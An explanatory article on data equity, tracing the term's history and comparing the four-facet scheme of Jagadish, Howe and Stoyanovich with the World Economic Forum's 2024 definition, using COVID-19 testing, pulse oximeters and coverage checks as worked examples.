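# Data equity: its definitions, and how it differs from algorithmic fairness and representative data

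## Where the term comes from and the ideas it uses

Data equity is a family of ideas about what those who collect, link, analyse, share and act on data owe to the people the data describe. Health researchers, computer scientists, statistical agencies and campaigners all use the term. They agree that data are less neutral than they look, but disagree about what follows from this. Some see people missing from the record as the main problem, while others care more about who controls the data or profits from them.

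A data system includes everything used to collect, store, link, analyse and share data and act on the results, including the people who run it and the rules they follow. A data subject is a person or community that the data describe. In *The Future of Privacy is Data Equity*, Howe, Jagadish and Stoyanovich (2020) argue that looking only at the technical parts of a data system misses many of its inequities, because these also depend on the people and the setting.

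### One record, from collection to reuse

A hypothetical cook in an American city wakes up with a cough in the spring of 2020. The cook is paid by the hour and has no health insurance. Most of the problems described below come from real cases collected in two papers by the computer scientists Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe, *The Many Facets of Data Equity* and *COVID-19 Brings Data Equity Challenges to the Fore* (2021).

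Before testing anyone, a health department has to decide what the test form will ask. Medical staff in many parts of the United States did not typically record race, so policymakers knew that COVID-19 was hitting some groups harder but could not study the gap as closely as they wanted. Louisiana was the first state to release demographic information with its case data, and for a time the only one. A form can also ask a sensible question but offer poor answer choices. For example, an age box marked "over 60" groups a 61-year-old who still works full days with a 95-year-old who no longer can. Some choices come even before the form is designed. *Foundations of Data Equity* (2021), a set of training slides from We All Count, a project on equity in data science, lists seven steps for a data project, with funding and motivation before design and collection.

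The cook may be missing from the completed table. Minority neighbourhoods may have fewer test sites, people without insurance may worry about the bill, and a long history of unfair treatment has made some African Americans wary of doctors. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 500 infections each, and testing finds 300 of them in one and 100 in the other. To an official reading the table, the better-tested neighbourhood would appear to have three times as much disease.

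If the cook does get tested and ends up in hospital, the data recorded there may still be wrong. A pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen by passing light through the skin, tends to read too high on people with darker skin. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study in which the device missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients at nearly three times the rate for White patients.

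Next an analyst wants to know how many of the cases are Black residents. The table has no column for race, so the analyst links it to census figures by zip code and assumes that the cases have the same racial mix as the area. If 200 people test positive in a zip code where 10% of residents are Black, the analyst estimates 20 Black cases. But if 120 of the 200 cases came from a prison where half the prisoners are Black, and the other 80 matched the local average, the true figure is 68. A prison outbreak did inflate the infection rate in Marion County, Ohio, which for a while in the summer of 2020 was the highest per head in the country.

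The step after linking is to build a model, a program that finds patterns in past records and uses them to make predictions. A model fitted to the case table above would predict little disease in the under-tested neighbourhood. A well-known example of a model inheriting a flaw from its data is the software Amazon built to screen job applicants. Amazon trained it on records of its existing employees, who were mostly men. Past discrimination had also held back the few women among them, and the model began to classify most women as unsuitable. Amazon dropped the project before launch.

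Officials who place testing vans according to the model's predictions will send few to the cook's part of town, so fewer people there will be tested and next month's table will undercount the neighbourhood again. Jagadish and colleagues describe the same loop in policing. Officers record jaywalking and minor drug possession mostly where they patrol, so a department that sends patrols where it has the most past records will produce more records there. The decision at the hospital is more immediate, because clinicians used oxygen readings to decide who needed treatment for COVID-19. According to the research that Wang and colleagues review, overestimates delayed care for Black and Hispanic patients.

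The cook probably has no say in whether their record is later shared or how it is reused. Jagadish and colleagues point out that most of the data analysts use were collected by someone else for another purpose, such as billing an insurer. A test result that led one person to stay at home can later be used to estimate how common the disease is or to plan the reopening of offices. Some reuses can hurt the people in the data. Contact-tracing apps may expose those who test positive to stigma or harassment, and published racial patterns, without context, can lead readers to false biological explanations. Refusing to share data also causes problems, since outsiders cannot then check a state's figures or combine them with other sources.

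The data life cycle is the series of stages that data pass through, from the decision to collect them to their reuse and deletion. The World Economic Forum's white paper *Advancing Data Equity* (2024) sorts these stages into three groups: input (collection and curation), process (processing and analysis) and output (from charts and sharing to reuse and disposal). The Forum warns that equity problems neglected in the early stages "cannot simply be remedied at a later stage." That seems right for some of the problems in the cook example and too strong for others. An epidemiologist can correct an undercount with a good separate estimate of how many infections went untested. A race column that nobody filled in is harder to fix, because the analyst needs a second dataset drawn from the same population, and the prison example shows how badly a poor match can turn out.

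### Equality, equity and two neighbouring ideas

Equality means treating everyone the same, while equity means adjusting treatment to need or past disadvantage so that the results are fair. For example, a town might run a health survey of its 10,000 households, 1,000 of which do not read English. Posting the same English questionnaire to every household would treat them all equally, but the town would get almost no answers from the 1,000. Spending extra money on translations and interviewers for those households would be unequal treatment, but it would give them a similar chance to answer. *Making Communities More Visible* (Ponce, Shimkhada and Adkins-Jackson, 2023), an article on American health data, uses whether a survey ran only in English or in several languages as an example of what data equity involves.

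The survey is an easy case, since translating the form takes nothing from the neighbours who read English except some public money. *A Conceptual Model for Context Awareness in Ethical Data Management* (Quintarelli, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder one, in which a company chooses which clerks to promote to manager. Under equality, the company ranks the clerks by performance and promotes those at the top. Under equity, it also checks the balance of, for example, men and women among clerks and managers, and may adjust the data before anyone makes the choice. If the number of posts is fixed, an adjustment that helps one clerk get promoted prevents another from being promoted. Much of the disagreement about equity in general concerns cases like this one, and people who would happily pay for the translations may object to the adjustment.

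Gender in that example is a protected attribute, meaning a trait, such as race or sex, on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. An employer who never records race cannot use that data to discriminate, but no one can use it to check for discrimination either. Most writers on data equity want the information recorded, with safeguards.

Data equity is closely related to two older ideas, algorithmic fairness and representative data. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when a model's predictions or decisions treat people or groups fairly. Computer scientists often define fairness as a statistical condition that the model has to meet. Some of these conditions compare similar individuals, and others compare whole groups.

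Representativeness is how well a dataset reflects the population someone wants to draw conclusions about. Lack of representativeness is a serious problem in genetics. Wang and colleagues counted the participants in two decades of studies linking genes to diseases and traits, and found that 87% were of European ancestry, compared with about 9% of the world's population.

Data equity draws on both. The cook's story also involves questions that neither was designed to address, such as who may see the records and who decides on their reuse.

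### How the term spread

The fairness sense of "data equity" developed in American public health. (The term also has an unrelated business sense, the economic value of a company's data, by analogy with brand equity. The software firm SAS was promoting that sense in 2013, according to Alsop (2013), *Unlocking the value of big data could add €27 billion*.) Wang and colleagues trace concern about equity in data back at least to a 2002 article on asbestos, whose author found too little detailed data to assess the risks to workers. The data equity movement, though, began with racial and ethnic categories, according to *Without Data Equity, We Will Not Achieve Health Equity*, a May 2024 Milbank Memorial Fund opinion piece by Ninez Ponce and other researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles.

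Early campaigners were bothered that a single category could cover very different people. American health statistics usually grouped Asian Americans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders together. Liver cancer rates for the combined group are double those of non-Hispanic white adults. *Trends in Clinical Research Including Asian American, Native Hawaiian, and Pacific Islander Participants*, a 2019 medical paper, also gives disaggregated figures, meaning figures broken down by group. Incidence is seven times higher for Laotian men than for non-Hispanic white adults, and nine times higher for Laotian women, which no one could learn from the combined figure. The paper defines data equity as the need for high-quality disaggregated data, a much narrower definition than most later ones.

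Campaigners had been using the term for years by then. In New York, a coalition of Asian American family organisations ran a campaign called "Invisible No More", and in 2012 it worked with legislators on state and city bills to standardise how agencies collect and report data on Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. *Invisible No More* (Abesamis-Mendoza and Leung, 2014), a conference abstract on the campaign, mentions colleagues already engaged in "data equity efforts" in other states and nationally, so the phrase probably did not start in New York. *Championing partnerships for data equity* (Ponce and others, 2015), an article, calls for health data that properly represent minority groups. Also in 2015, the Asian & Pacific Islander American Health Forum (APIAHF) received foundation money for a Data Equity Project, which it carried out with six community organisations.

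In the late 2010s the term moved into professional training and its scope widened. We All Count was presenting its material by April 2019, and it applied the idea to any data project, not only those about health. In *Foundations of Data Equity*, an account of a workshop they attended in June 2020, Lippert and Andrews say the term had been new to them shortly before. Separately, Actionable Intelligence for Social Policy, which works with governments that link their administrative records, brought together officials, community organisations and advocates in 2018 and 2019. Hawn Nelson, Zanti and colleagues describe in *Centering community involvement and equity across the data life cycle* how that work led to a toolkit in 2020 and a new edition in 2025.

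Computer scientists were using the term "data equity" by September 2019, when Michigan News published *U-M receives $2M NSF grant to explore data equity systems*. Wang and colleagues date its arrival in the field slightly too late, to the COVID-19 pandemic, which began months after that article. The grant team, which included Jagadish, Howe and Stoyanovich, aimed to let researchers use sensitive data without misusing or misreading them. The pandemic then gave the idea urgent examples and a large audience. Jagadish, Howe and Stoyanovich held an online workshop in March 2020, and that October they set out four classes of data equity, covering who is in the data, what the data record, who has access and what happens to the people affected. Their 2021 papers developed the scheme, and much later work in computing and policy builds on it.

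Governments and international bodies later took up the idea. An executive order by President Biden in January 2021 led to an Equitable Data Working Group, whose April 2022 recommendations included more use of disaggregated data. In 2023 the World Economic Forum set up a council of experts on data equity, which published its first paper that year and a full definition in September 2024. By then, people working on official statistics had also taken up the idea.

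The Forum wrote in its 2024 white paper that data equity "lacks a clear, widely accepted definition in policy circles and academic literature." Ponce and colleagues had conceded much the same about their own definitions a year earlier. The Forum argued that this ambiguity could make inequities worse, because organisations would act on conflicting interpretations with no benchmark to measure themselves against. This is plausible, but the Forum gives no example, and some of the definitions it describes as conflicting may simply suit different purposes. Less than a year later, Wang and colleagues, who knew the white paper well, proposed their own working definition for public health.

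The main positions are these:

- Data systems researchers look for inequity in four places, from the rows of a table to the effects of a system in use.
- The World Economic Forum treats data equity as a shared responsibility for fair practice across the whole life cycle.
- United Nations bodies and official statisticians put more weight on whether countries and communities get a fair share of the benefits of data.
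- Practitioners, public agencies and health researchers tend to define it through the work itself, such as the steps of a project or the groups that a survey must be able to show.
- Scholars of data justice, and advocates of Indigenous peoples' right to govern their own data, ask who holds power over data in the first place.

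## Data systems research: four kinds of inequity in data

The first of these positions comes from researchers who build and study databases. In their scheme, representation equity is roughly about the rows of a table, and feature equity is about its columns. Access equity covers who can see and use the data, and outcome equity covers what happens to people once someone acts on the data.

### How the scheme changed between 2020 and 2022

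Howe and colleagues were the first to define the four facets, in a two-page note in 2020. They described each as a task: make under-recorded groups more visible, link datasets, provide access, and monitor systems after release. In March 2021 Jagadish and colleagues repeated these definitions with small changes in their COVID-19 paper. They added a design for a data-sharing system and warned that work of this kind can leave unequal social structures unchanged.

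That same month Jagadish and colleagues presented an extended abstract of *The Many Facets of Data Equity* at a workshop. In it they say they found the facets, which they call "a rough taxonomy", by examining dozens of examples. They also rewrote most of the definitions as conditions instead of tasks. Feature equity, for example, had meant linking datasets and now meant having the variables an analysis needs. An engineer can use a task to decide what to build, but a condition is more useful for checking an existing dataset.

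A journal article with the same title appeared online in August 2022. In its abstract, Jagadish and colleagues criticise their own field for isolating equity problems to fit narrow technical solutions, and propose a research agenda. Wang and colleagues see the article's main addition as its argument that designers should think about equity from the beginning of an AI system. The World Economic Forum later built its own framework on the four facets.

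### Representation equity

The 2020 definition of representation equity is "increasing the visibility" of groups that have historically been under-represented in the data record. This fits the earlier COVID-19 case table, where a lack of testing made one neighbourhood look healthier than it was. The definition fits police records badly, because officers record more offences where they patrol and also choose whether to let each jaywalker off, a choice that Jagadish and colleagues describe as historically racially biased.

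Suppose people jaywalk 1,000 times in each of two districts. Officers see 100 of these offences in the heavily patrolled district and record 80. In the other district they see 20 and record 8. The records show ten times as much jaywalking in the first district, though the true numbers are equal. Its residents are already overrepresented in the records, and a remedy that made them more visible would hurt them. The extended abstract avoids this problem by starting from "material deviations between the data record and the world", which covers recording people too often as well as too rarely.

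Street Bump, a smartphone app for finding potholes in Boston, is their best-known example that is not directly about people. Contractors and public works crews normally found the city's potholes, which took a lot of time and missed some. The City of Boston hoped residents could find more just by driving with the app turned on. According to Planetizen's *A Smooth Process for Detecting Potholes*, the app used a phone's sensors to pick up vibrations and sent them to the city with the GPS location, where software checked whether there was a pothole.

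Better-off residents were more likely to own smartphones. Jagadish and colleagues add that they were also more likely to install the app, because their past experience gave them more faith in government. Without intervention, the app would have produced a good map of the streets these residents used and a poor map of everyone else's. The city anticipated this and sent its own crews to run the app in poorer neighbourhoods. Because officials prevented the inequity, Street Bump is weak evidence of actual harm. The app also had few users at first. Jagadish and colleagues write that many citizens installed it, but MPR News' *Potholes?* (2012), published about a month after the release, put the number of downloads at "a couple of hundred".

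A similar pattern appeared in Boston's 311 service, which takes non-emergency requests from residents. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication on city government, found that reports from Jamaica Plain grew by 234.5%, compared with 82.3% citywide. The neighbourhood is younger, more educated and more comfortable with technology than the rest of Boston. This is consistent with the Street Bump story, though reports could also have grown because the neighbourhood had more problems.

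Poor representation can misdirect public money and make a model less accurate for the people least represented in its training data. Facial recognition systems, for example, are considerably more accurate for white men than for women or people of color. The same problem can arise with data that is not about people. Rich countries have many more weather stations than poor ones, so forecasts for poor countries can be less accurate.

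### A coverage check on a small table

The main technical remedy predates the four facets. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) shows how to find groups with too few rows and fill the gaps with little extra data. It defines a "pattern" as a description that fixes some attributes and leaves the others open, such as "uninsured, any age, any neighbourhood". The coverage of a pattern is the number of rows that match it. The analyst sets a threshold (a statistical rule of thumb suggests about 30) and treats any pattern below it as uncovered.

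Here is an invented table of 360 COVID-19 tests from two neighbourhoods, Hill and River.

| | Under 60 | 60 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, insured | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Hill, uninsured | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| River, insured | 70 | 35 | 105 |
| River, uninsured | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 250 | 110 | 360 |

Two gaps appear only when an analyst checks pairs of attributes. There are just 25 uninsured people from Hill, and just 15 uninsured people aged 60 or over (5 from Hill and 10 from River). Checking one attribute at a time misses both gaps, because the smallest single group, the uninsured, has 75 tests, well above 30.

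With all three attributes fixed, three cells have fewer than 30 people, with counts of 20, 5 and 10. Each lies inside one of the two gaps already found, so listing them would only make the output longer. Asudeh and colleagues report only the widest gaps, which they call maximal uncovered patterns, and in this table those are the two already found.

A person could check the table's 27 possible patterns by hand, but thirteen yes-or-no attributes would give about 1.6 million. Asudeh and colleagues reduce the work by using the fact that everything inside an uncovered pattern must also be uncovered, so a program can start with the most general patterns and stop going down a branch as soon as it finds a gap. They also proved that no method can be fast on every dataset, because the number of maximal gaps can grow exponentially. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a threshold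 of 50, they found several thousand maximal gaps.

The next step is to decide which new data to collect. Closing the two gaps separately would take 5 more uninsured people from Hill and 15 more uninsured people aged 60 or over, 20 in total. But an older uninsured person from Hill counts towards both gaps, so 15 new tests of older uninsured people are enough if at least 5 of them live in Hill. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard for large tables, so Asudeh and colleagues repeatedly pick the combination that fills the most remaining gaps. This gives a good answer, but not always the smallest set.

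Those 15 tests would cover every pair of attributes. Covering every combination of all three would take 55 tests, because the cells no longer overlap, so each one has to reach 30 separately.

Asudeh and colleagues leave it to someone who knows the subject to choose the attributes and judge whether a gap matters. An expert might decide that a low count of uninsured people over 65 is accurate, because most Americans that age have health insurance through Medicare. Other gaps are impossible combinations, such as the paper's example of pregnant men.

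They tested the effect of such gaps using the criminal records of 6,889 people, which the news organisation ProPublica published while investigating racial bias in risk scores. With a threshold of 10, they found no gaps in sex, age, race or marital status alone, but 65 maximal gaps in combinations of these attributes. For example, the data contained only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times.

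They then trained a simple model to predict re-offending. It was right 76% of the time overall. But when the training data contained no Hispanic women, it was right less than half the time on a test group of 20 Hispanic women. Adding Hispanic women to the training data in batches of 20 raised accuracy for that group, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%, so someone looking only at that figure would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

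A test group of 20 is very small, since each person moves the accuracy by five percentage points. More seriously, the researchers inferred who had "re-offended" from the number of prior offences on each person's record. If police record some groups' offences more often than others', adding rows will make the model better at predicting police records, but not necessarily behaviour. A coverage check would not detect this problem because it counts rows without testing their accuracy.

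Jagadish and colleagues combine coverage checks with database repair, which means changing a dataset until it satisfies a stated rule. They argue that this kind of work is needed throughout data processing, whereas most research on AI bias deals only with the final learning step.

### Feature equity

In the 2020 note, feature equity means making it easier to link datasets, so that analysts have variables that help them expose and measure inequity. The extended abstract defines it as the availability of the variables needed to represent members of every group and carry out the desired analyses, particularly studies of inequity. This definition also covers the design of the form used to collect the data. If the only options for gender are male and female, some people have no accurate answer, and linking the table to another with the same two options will not help.

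The "over 60" age box mentioned earlier raises a similar problem, as does a lowest band of "under 20", which puts toddlers with teenagers. Jagadish and colleagues accept such bands when the analysis does not depend on age differences within them. A table can therefore be adequate for its original purpose but inadequate for the next one, which matters a great deal when most data get reused.

Some datasets lack entire columns. Eviction records typically leave out race and gender, which makes it hard to see whether evictions fall more heavily on some groups. In *Some Interpretations of Data Equity*, slides by Howe, Jagadish and Stoyanovich include a news report that race and ethnicity were missing for about half of the COVID-19 cases reported in the United States.

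When only Louisiana was publishing demographic data on its cases, researchers studying racial gaps had three choices. They could study Louisiana alone, which limited the relevance of the results. They could assume that other states were like Louisiana, which Jagadish and colleagues call unsound in general. Or they could find a second dataset that sampled the same population and recorded race, and use its racial distribution to infer the missing information. Software can help with both the search and the inference.

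Guessing race from a postcode is the crudest method. It doesn't work for individuals, because people of different races share postcodes, and it can give wrong totals, as the prison outbreak described earlier showed. Even without prisons, an analyst can't use it to find out whether infection rates differ by race within a postcode, because it assumes they don't. For example, suppose a postcode has 1,000 Black residents, 9,000 white residents and 200 cases of the disease. An analyst who assumes that cases match the local population will assign 20 to Black residents and 180 to white residents, an infection rate of 2% for both. If the true number of Black cases were 60, the rates would be 6% and about 1.6%, but the method would still give 2% for both.

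Adding patterns in first and last names helps because neighbours' names differ, but errors remain, and the choice of data source introduces more. For example, income that people reported to qualify for housing services will have different biases from income estimated from their shopping.

Howe's group has also tried to build better variables in advance. Its EquiTensors project combines many city datasets into inputs for predictive models. Howe told Government Technology that the project began with the observation that most open data go largely unused, partly because their reliability and structure vary so much. The group adjusts the combined data for fairness using a second model that is trained to predict the protected attribute from them. Jagadish and colleagues report that the resulting predictions were about as accurate as those from models trained on datasets chosen by hand.

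The adjustment is meant to remove traces of race from the data, while the rest of feature equity involves recording race to detect inequity. People can still do both if a model makes predictions from the adjusted data and an auditor keeps the race column to check the results. This only works if someone collected the race column.

### Access equity

The first definition of access equity covers access to data and data products "across domains and levels of expertise". In their COVID-19 paper, Jagadish and colleagues changed this to "equitable and participatory" access. The extended abstract then added access to models and access for different roles. It was the first of the three versions to explicitly include data subjects, whom it named alongside analysts and the aggregators who assemble the data.

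Jagadish and colleagues' main example is the relationship between a company and its customers. The company holds records of thousands of people and can use them to predict how a customer will behave. Each customer sees only their own dealings with the company and seldom has the tools to predict what it will do. The researchers call privacy policies a tiny step towards correcting this. They see more value in the right under European data protection law to see information about oneself. That right lets customers find errors in their own records but not compare their treatment with anyone else's, so much of the asymmetry remains.

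More access to data is not always fairer. The 2020 slides quote a report saying that companies including Faculty and Palantir originally received intellectual property rights in work with England's National Health Service data, and could train their models on the data and profit from them. The worry there was that private firms had too much access. Access is too limited when researchers hold on to data until they have published, or when government agencies withhold it out of parochial thinking or local politics. Patients and citizens may also have good reasons to keep their own records private, since ingenious people have often identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data.

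The proposed remedy for some of these problems is a "nutritional label", a short summary of what is in a dataset or model and what it is fit for. Like the label on a food packet, it should let users judge data without reading their full processing history. MIDAS's *Framework for Integrative Data Equity Systems*, a project page from a data science institute at the University of Michigan, shows one for a ranking of American computer science departments. The label shows that the ranking depends heavily on publication counts, includes large and small departments from all parts of the country, and is stable but may be unfair to small departments.

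Labels can also help officials decide how widely to release a dataset, so they do not have to choose between publishing everything and showing it only to a few privileged institutions. New America's *Follow the Data! Algorithmic Transparency Starts with Data Transparency* similarly proposes that government agencies publish statistical summaries, and sometimes artificial data, when they cannot release the original data for privacy reasons.

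What a label should contain depends on how it will be used. A label that warns a researcher about missing rows may not help a patient who wants to know why a hospital turned them away. Jagadish and colleagues recognise that most people affected by data systems have little time to study them, and argue that people who present results should do so in a way that busy readers will not misread. Labels seem likely to help analysts well before they help data subjects.

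### Outcome equity

Outcome equity was first defined as "monitoring and mitigating unintended consequences" for groups that a system affects, directly or indirectly, after its release. In the extended abstract, it concerns unanticipated consequences outside the system's direct control. It is a separate facet because good data and fair processing do not guarantee good results.

Jagadish and colleagues give the example of a bus route system in Boston. By their account, the optimised routes used resources better and were more equitable, but families rejected them because they disrupted family schedules. Checking the data or the calculated routes would not have revealed this problem, because someone would have had to ask families how they organised their days.

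Jagadish and colleagues do not say which families objected. The objectors may have been poorer parents with rigid working hours, in which case the planners had overlooked a real burden. They may equally have been families whom the old routes served well, in which case giving in to them would have preserved the inequity. Monitoring can show that people are unhappy with a system, but someone still has to work out who they are and whether their complaint is fair.

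Monitoring has to continue because a model can get worse without anyone changing it, for example when the population changes or a second city adopts a model that the first city built. According to the extended abstract, such shifts can make a model less accurate, require periodic retraining and undermine trust. It suggests that techniques like those the researchers use to adapt a model to a new setting can help. It also calls for public accountability. For instance, a job seeker should learn which qualifications a hiring tool used and why they are relevant to the job.

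Explaining a result does not correct mistakes in it, so people also need a way to challenge it. The researchers offer credit scores as an imperfect but useful model. Americans can see their score and what lenders have reported about them, have some idea of what goes into the score, and can dispute errors, which is much more than most data systems allow.

The meaning of "outcome" varies somewhat between sources. The 2020 slides illustrate outcome equity with figures for Chicago, where Black residents made up 30% of the population but nearly 70% of COVID-19 deaths, a death rate roughly five times that of everyone else. Unequal housing, work and medical care could produce this disparity in people's lives even with perfect records. The written definitions are narrower and cover the effects of a data system. Wang and colleagues treat data equity as a necessary first step that does not guarantee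 equitable decisions, while the four-facet scheme counts the results of decisions as part of data equity. Someone who says that a project has "achieved data equity" could therefore mean quite different things.

### Data equity systems

A data equity system combines software with rules and people who oversee its use. In the 2020 note, Howe and colleagues describe systems that accept sensitive and possibly biased data from public and private sources, clean and link them, produce bias-adjusted results, and control access. The researchers' own design, named FIDES (Framework for Integrative Data Equity Systems) in the COVID-19 paper, resembles an open data repository but would also accept data too sensitive to publish.

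For example, a hospital group and a city housing office might both hold records that would help explain why a disease spreads faster in some areas, but be afraid to publish them. In a system like FIDES, both would deposit their data. Software would look for under-covered groups, help link the two sets of records, attach a label, and record where the data came from and what happened to them. Under the rules, an outside researcher might receive a partly artificial version that keeps the useful patterns and protects individuals. Patients, tenants and officials would have a say in the system's design and oversight, which would distinguish it from an ordinary database with better statistics.

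Consultation is slow, as became obvious during the pandemic. Jagadish and colleagues mention evidence that regulatory hurdles in Seattle prevented a rapid response. They propose a "fire alarm" rule that lets a person release data in an emergency without the usual process. By doing so, the person asserts that they have evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and accepts an investigation afterwards. If private information leaks, the person must show that the emergency was real. Officials could rehearse the procedure, as emergency services do.

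The rule gives officials reason to act and to be careful, but it could also discourage junior staff from acting if they fear the investigation more than delay. The 2021 papers present FIDES as design principles and tools. They report no trial of a complete system, so it remains unclear whether the governance would work as intended.

### What the four facets leave open

The researchers themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that efforts on data equity may turn into what the sociologist Ruha Benjamin calls "happy talk", in which people celebrate difference without seriously challenging structural inequality. For instance, even with a perfect pothole map, Boston could still repair its richer streets first.

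The researchers propose building some systems specifically to reduce inequity. One example is a program that helps people submit insurance claims for the largest possible payment, to counteract the models that insurers use to pay less. The COVID-19 paper describes the goal in stronger terms, as "anti-oppression", while the extended abstract speaks of furthering equity. The abstract also acknowledges that not every system can have this purpose, so the facets are still needed for the others.

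*Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a literature review, argues that better and more representative data only partly serve equity, and that developers should ask whether to go ahead at all before collecting any data. A team using the four facets as a checklist could easily skip that question, because every facet assumes that there will be a dataset.

The picture of rows and columns leaves out errors in the recorded values. When a pulse oximeter overestimates a Black patient's blood oxygen, the patient has a row and the oxygen reading has a column, but the number in the cell is wrong. This could be called a failure of representation, since the record deviates from the world, but more rows from the same device would not correct it. Public health researchers call such errors information bias. In *Data (in)equities in data science*, Rountree, Parikh and Mukherjee (2026) use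 the oximeter example to make a broader criticism. They find that the core concepts of data equity remain largely abstract and lack the mathematical precision needed for practical use, and they argue that statisticians should turn them into testable statements for each problem. The coverage check already does this for one part of one facet, but these papers contain nothing as exact for access or outcome equity.

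The facets also do not rank the claims of different people when those claims conflict. For example, publishing detailed case figures helps outside researchers (access) but may expose a small community to stigma (outcome). The fire alarm rule determines who is responsible for such a decision, but not how much stigma is acceptable for a given gain in knowledge.

Even the coverage check has this problem. Suppose the health department in the invented example can afford 30 more tests, and three cells fall below the threshold. It could close two of the gaps with 10 tests for younger uninsured people in Hill and 20 for older uninsured people in River. Older uninsured people in Hill, who have the fewest records, would still have only five tests. If the department instead gave that group 25 more tests, it would close only one gap. A planner who wants to close the most gaps would choose the first plan,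 and one who puts the worst-recorded group first would choose the second.

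## The World Economic Forum's definition

The World Economic Forum, a Geneva-based organisation that brings together business and government leaders, started from the four facets and ended with a much broader definition. A council of experts developed it in three documents: a briefing paper in October 2023, a formal definition in June 2024 and a white paper that September. On its page, *Global Future Council on the Future of Data Equity*, the council originally described its mission in terms of power, warning that new data systems were deepening existing inequalities and creating new groups of "haves and have nots".

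By 2024 the council had 20 members. JoAnn Stonier of Mastercard and Lauren Woodman of DataKind, a non-profit, chaired it. Its members included people from Salesforce, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Palantir, digital rights groups, universities, a United Nations office and the governments of Saudi Arabia and Rwanda. The head of the Swiss Federal Statistical Office was the only national statistician. Another member, Māui Hudson, a scholar of Māori data governance at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, had helped write the model on which the council later built its framework.

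Palantir was one of the firms in the earlier example of companies gaining too much from National Health Service data, so some readers will see its seat on the council as a conflict of interest. But a definition written without data companies might be less likely to change what they do. In any case, council members did not commit their employers to the definition. The World Economic Forum says in a disclaimer that the white paper's findings do not necessarily represent its own views or those of all its members.

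### Four facets in three stages

The World Economic Forum's *Data Equity* (2023) is mostly about foundation models, which developers train on very large and varied collections of data and then adapt to many uses. To provide a shared vocabulary, it borrows the four facets of data equity and sorts them into three stages. Representation and feature equity matter at the input stage, when developers gather training data. Both matter again at the algorithm stage, along with access equity. The output stage involves access and outcome equity.

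Suppose a company trains a chatbot mainly on English text. People who write to it in a smaller language get worse answers, which is an input problem. Outsiders cannot tell why because the company does not publish its sources, which is an access problem at the algorithm stage. If users then post the chatbot's clumsy translations online and developers collect them as training text, the next model learns those mistakes.

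The council also added procedural and decision-making equity, which covers open decisions, inclusive development and fair treatment of the workers who build and deploy technology. The other four facets don't clearly apply to the wages of a person paid to label images for a training set, who may be neither a data subject nor an analyst.

The council named two more kinds of equity but left them out of its definition because neither is unique to generative AI or to technology. Temporal equity concerns sustainability and long-term effects, and relational equity concerns the relationships between the parties involved. The reason for excluding them is weak, because the council kept procedural equity after describing it as broadly applicable to technology.

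The 2023 paper makes stronger proposals about money than the later documents. It covers cases where data from one region mainly improve a system that someone in another region controls, and it calls for "co-ownership rights over the AI system" and a share of the profits for contributors. It also notes that including more people can mean watching them more closely. The council expected standards to vary by use. A commercial product might mainly need to disclose whose data it covers, while a system for allocating welfare might have to include every relevant community.

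### The definition, clause by clause

The World Economic Forum's *Defining Data Equity* (2024) formally defines data equity as the "shared responsibility for fair data practices", which must respect and promote human rights, opportunity and dignity. It calls for collective action so that systems built on data lead to "fair, just and beneficial outcomes for all" individuals, groups and communities. It adds that data practices affect people's human rights, and through them their access to social, economic, natural and cultural resources.

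The four facets describe conditions that a dataset or system can meet, but the council defines data equity as a responsibility, which only people can have. Read strictly, this definition means that no dataset could have data equity. The council does not keep to this reading, since it also writes that good design and governance can achieve data equity.

The word "shared" in the definition implies that everyone is responsible, and the council singles out those who design and use automated decision systems. Suppose a hospital gives patient records to a software firm, which builds a tool for ranking emergency patients and sells it to a second hospital, where it works badly for patients. The first hospital bears some responsibility because the council expects data collectors to think about harmful reuse. The firm and the second hospital bear some too, but the definition does not divide responsibility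 among the three. If each assumed that another had checked the tool, it would be hard to show which had failed.

This responsibility extends to anyone whose human rights the system affects, directly or indirectly. It therefore includes the second hospital's patients, even though none of their records went into the tool. In 2023 the council also listed "enterprises" among those whose equity was at stake, but the 2024 definition omits them.

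The responsibility covers all data practices, from collection to the use of the results. The council wants people to look beyond what "data is" to what "data does", and it gives the most weight to the effects.

The hardest part is judging success, because the council does not define "fair", "just" or "beneficial". Suppose a city uses phone location data to redraw its bus routes. The new routes save 95,000 riders five minutes a day each but add twenty minutes a day for each of 5,000 others. Riders as a group save 375,000 minutes a day, but the change does not benefit all of them. Taken literally, "for all" would rule out the new routes. It would also rule out moving buses from a rich district to a poor one, which many people would consider equitable.

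Human rights are the firmest standard in the definition, because courts already enforce rights to privacy and against discrimination, and an organisation cannot rewrite them. However, human rights treaties mainly bind governments, while companies hold much of the data. Some inequities also fall short of a rights violation. For example, a bad pothole map of a poor neighbourhood is unfair, but few courts would call it a breach of human rights. The words "opportunity and dignity" may cover such cases, though they are vaguer. The definition omits "power", the subject of the council's original mission.

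### Six equities along the life cycle

The same document lists six kinds of equity along the data life cycle:

| Equity | What it concerns | Nearest idea in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Input | How people collect and construct the data | The input stage |
| Access | How people make the data available | Access equity |
| Representation | Whether the data are representative and relevant for their context and purpose | Representation equity |
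| Process, or algorithmic | How people process and interpret the data | The algorithm stage |
| Outcome | The results that the data produce or inform | Outcome equity |
| Value | How contributors share in the value of the data | Part of the output stage |

The list combines three of the earlier facets with two of the earlier stages and one new name, so its entries overlap. For example, a health survey that reaches too few uninsured people fails on both input and representation.

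Feature equity is no longer a named type, but parts of it remain. The council still wants people to collect data in a way that lets analysts identify different groups. The September white paper includes a case on lending to women in emerging markets, where lenders often have no figures broken down by gender and may not record income from informal work. Both gaps are missing columns in the data. A team checking the six named types could find plenty of women in the table, conclude that representation was adequate, and never notice that informal income was missing.

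Value equity is the clearest addition. The council wants people to benefit from what others make from their data, which none of the four facets covers. But the definition drops "co-ownership" and keeps only the sharing of value. The council also wants the people represented in the data to help define the data, which goes further than letting them see their records.

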